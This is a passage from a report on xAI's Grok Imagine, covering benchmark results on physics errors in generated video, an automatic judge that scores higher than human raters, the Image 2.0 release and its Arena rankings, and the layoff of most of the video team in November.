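| Wan 2.7 | 55.5 | 41.4 | 44.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 16.9 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Grok Imagine came fourth. It completed nearly as much of the tasks as the people who failed on purpose or by accident, but its physics score was half of theirs. Typical errors across the models included objects passing through closed lids, a second copy of a part appearing in the hand while the original stayed in place, and lids turning around the wrong axis. Attaching one thing to another was the hardest kind of step.

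With 75 scored videos per model, the 14-point gap between Grok Imagine and Seedance is probably real. The five-point gap between Grok Imagine and MiniMax could easily be due to chance, since scores varied a lot between attempts at the same task.

The time limit also put the models at a disadvantage. People who succeeded took a median of 20.4 seconds, while the videos could last at most 15 seconds (ten for Wan), so a model that skipped a step may have run out of time. That cannot be the main explanation, though, because scores were only slightly lower on longer tasks, and a lack of time doesn't explain errors such as a toothbrush passing through a closed lid.

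An automatic judge built on a Google model gave Grok Imagine 69.5 overall on the full set of tasks, almost 20 points more than human raters gave it on the 25 tasks they scored. Most of the difference is in the physics score. Irawan and colleagues found that the judge often misses errors between the frames it examines, so the human scores are more trustworthy.

The benchmark did not include version 1.0, so it cannot confirm or refute xAI's claim of better physics. It also used 480p video and did not assess sound, although xAI had promised or delivered improvements in both resolution and sound.

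### Image 2.0

On August 7, xAI released a new model for still pictures, described in *Image 2.0* (xAI, 2026). Aurora regenerated the whole picture for every edit. The new model addresses this weakness with tools such as the "magic wand", which edits only the region a user points at. Users can also cut out a subject with a transparent background or combine up to five pictures in one.

xAI reported second place in Arena's rankings for both generating and editing images. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 led by 1,380 points to 1,320 in the first and 1,463 to 1,439 in the second, according to DataNorth's *SpaceXAI releases Grok Imagine Image 2.0* (2026). Voters would thus choose xAI's picture about 41 percent of the time when both models start from text, and its edit about 47 percent of the time. On August 10 Microsoft announced that its own model was now second in text-to-image, as Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6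 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) records.

Images made with Image 2.0 can also serve as references for video. xAI showed how to generate an archer, a frozen harbor, a war camp and a carved knife separately but in one style, as material for a film. According to BASENOR, a later update to the agent also built on Image 2.0 and was meant to improve storytelling.

### The November layoffs

xAI's release notes, last updated on November 2, list no video model after version 1.5. About a week later, the company dismissed around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine. That was most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, which implies that the team had fewer than 120 members. The former program manager's figure of more than 300 must have included people who worked on other products or had already left.

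A few employees remain to keep the tool running, and users still have access. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* that the company was moving its resources to coding tools and Grok Bot, an agent that works on its own computer in the cloud. On November 14, a day after these reports, the Grok Imagine team announced that people could now create images and videos inside the Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). The change did not come with a new video model.
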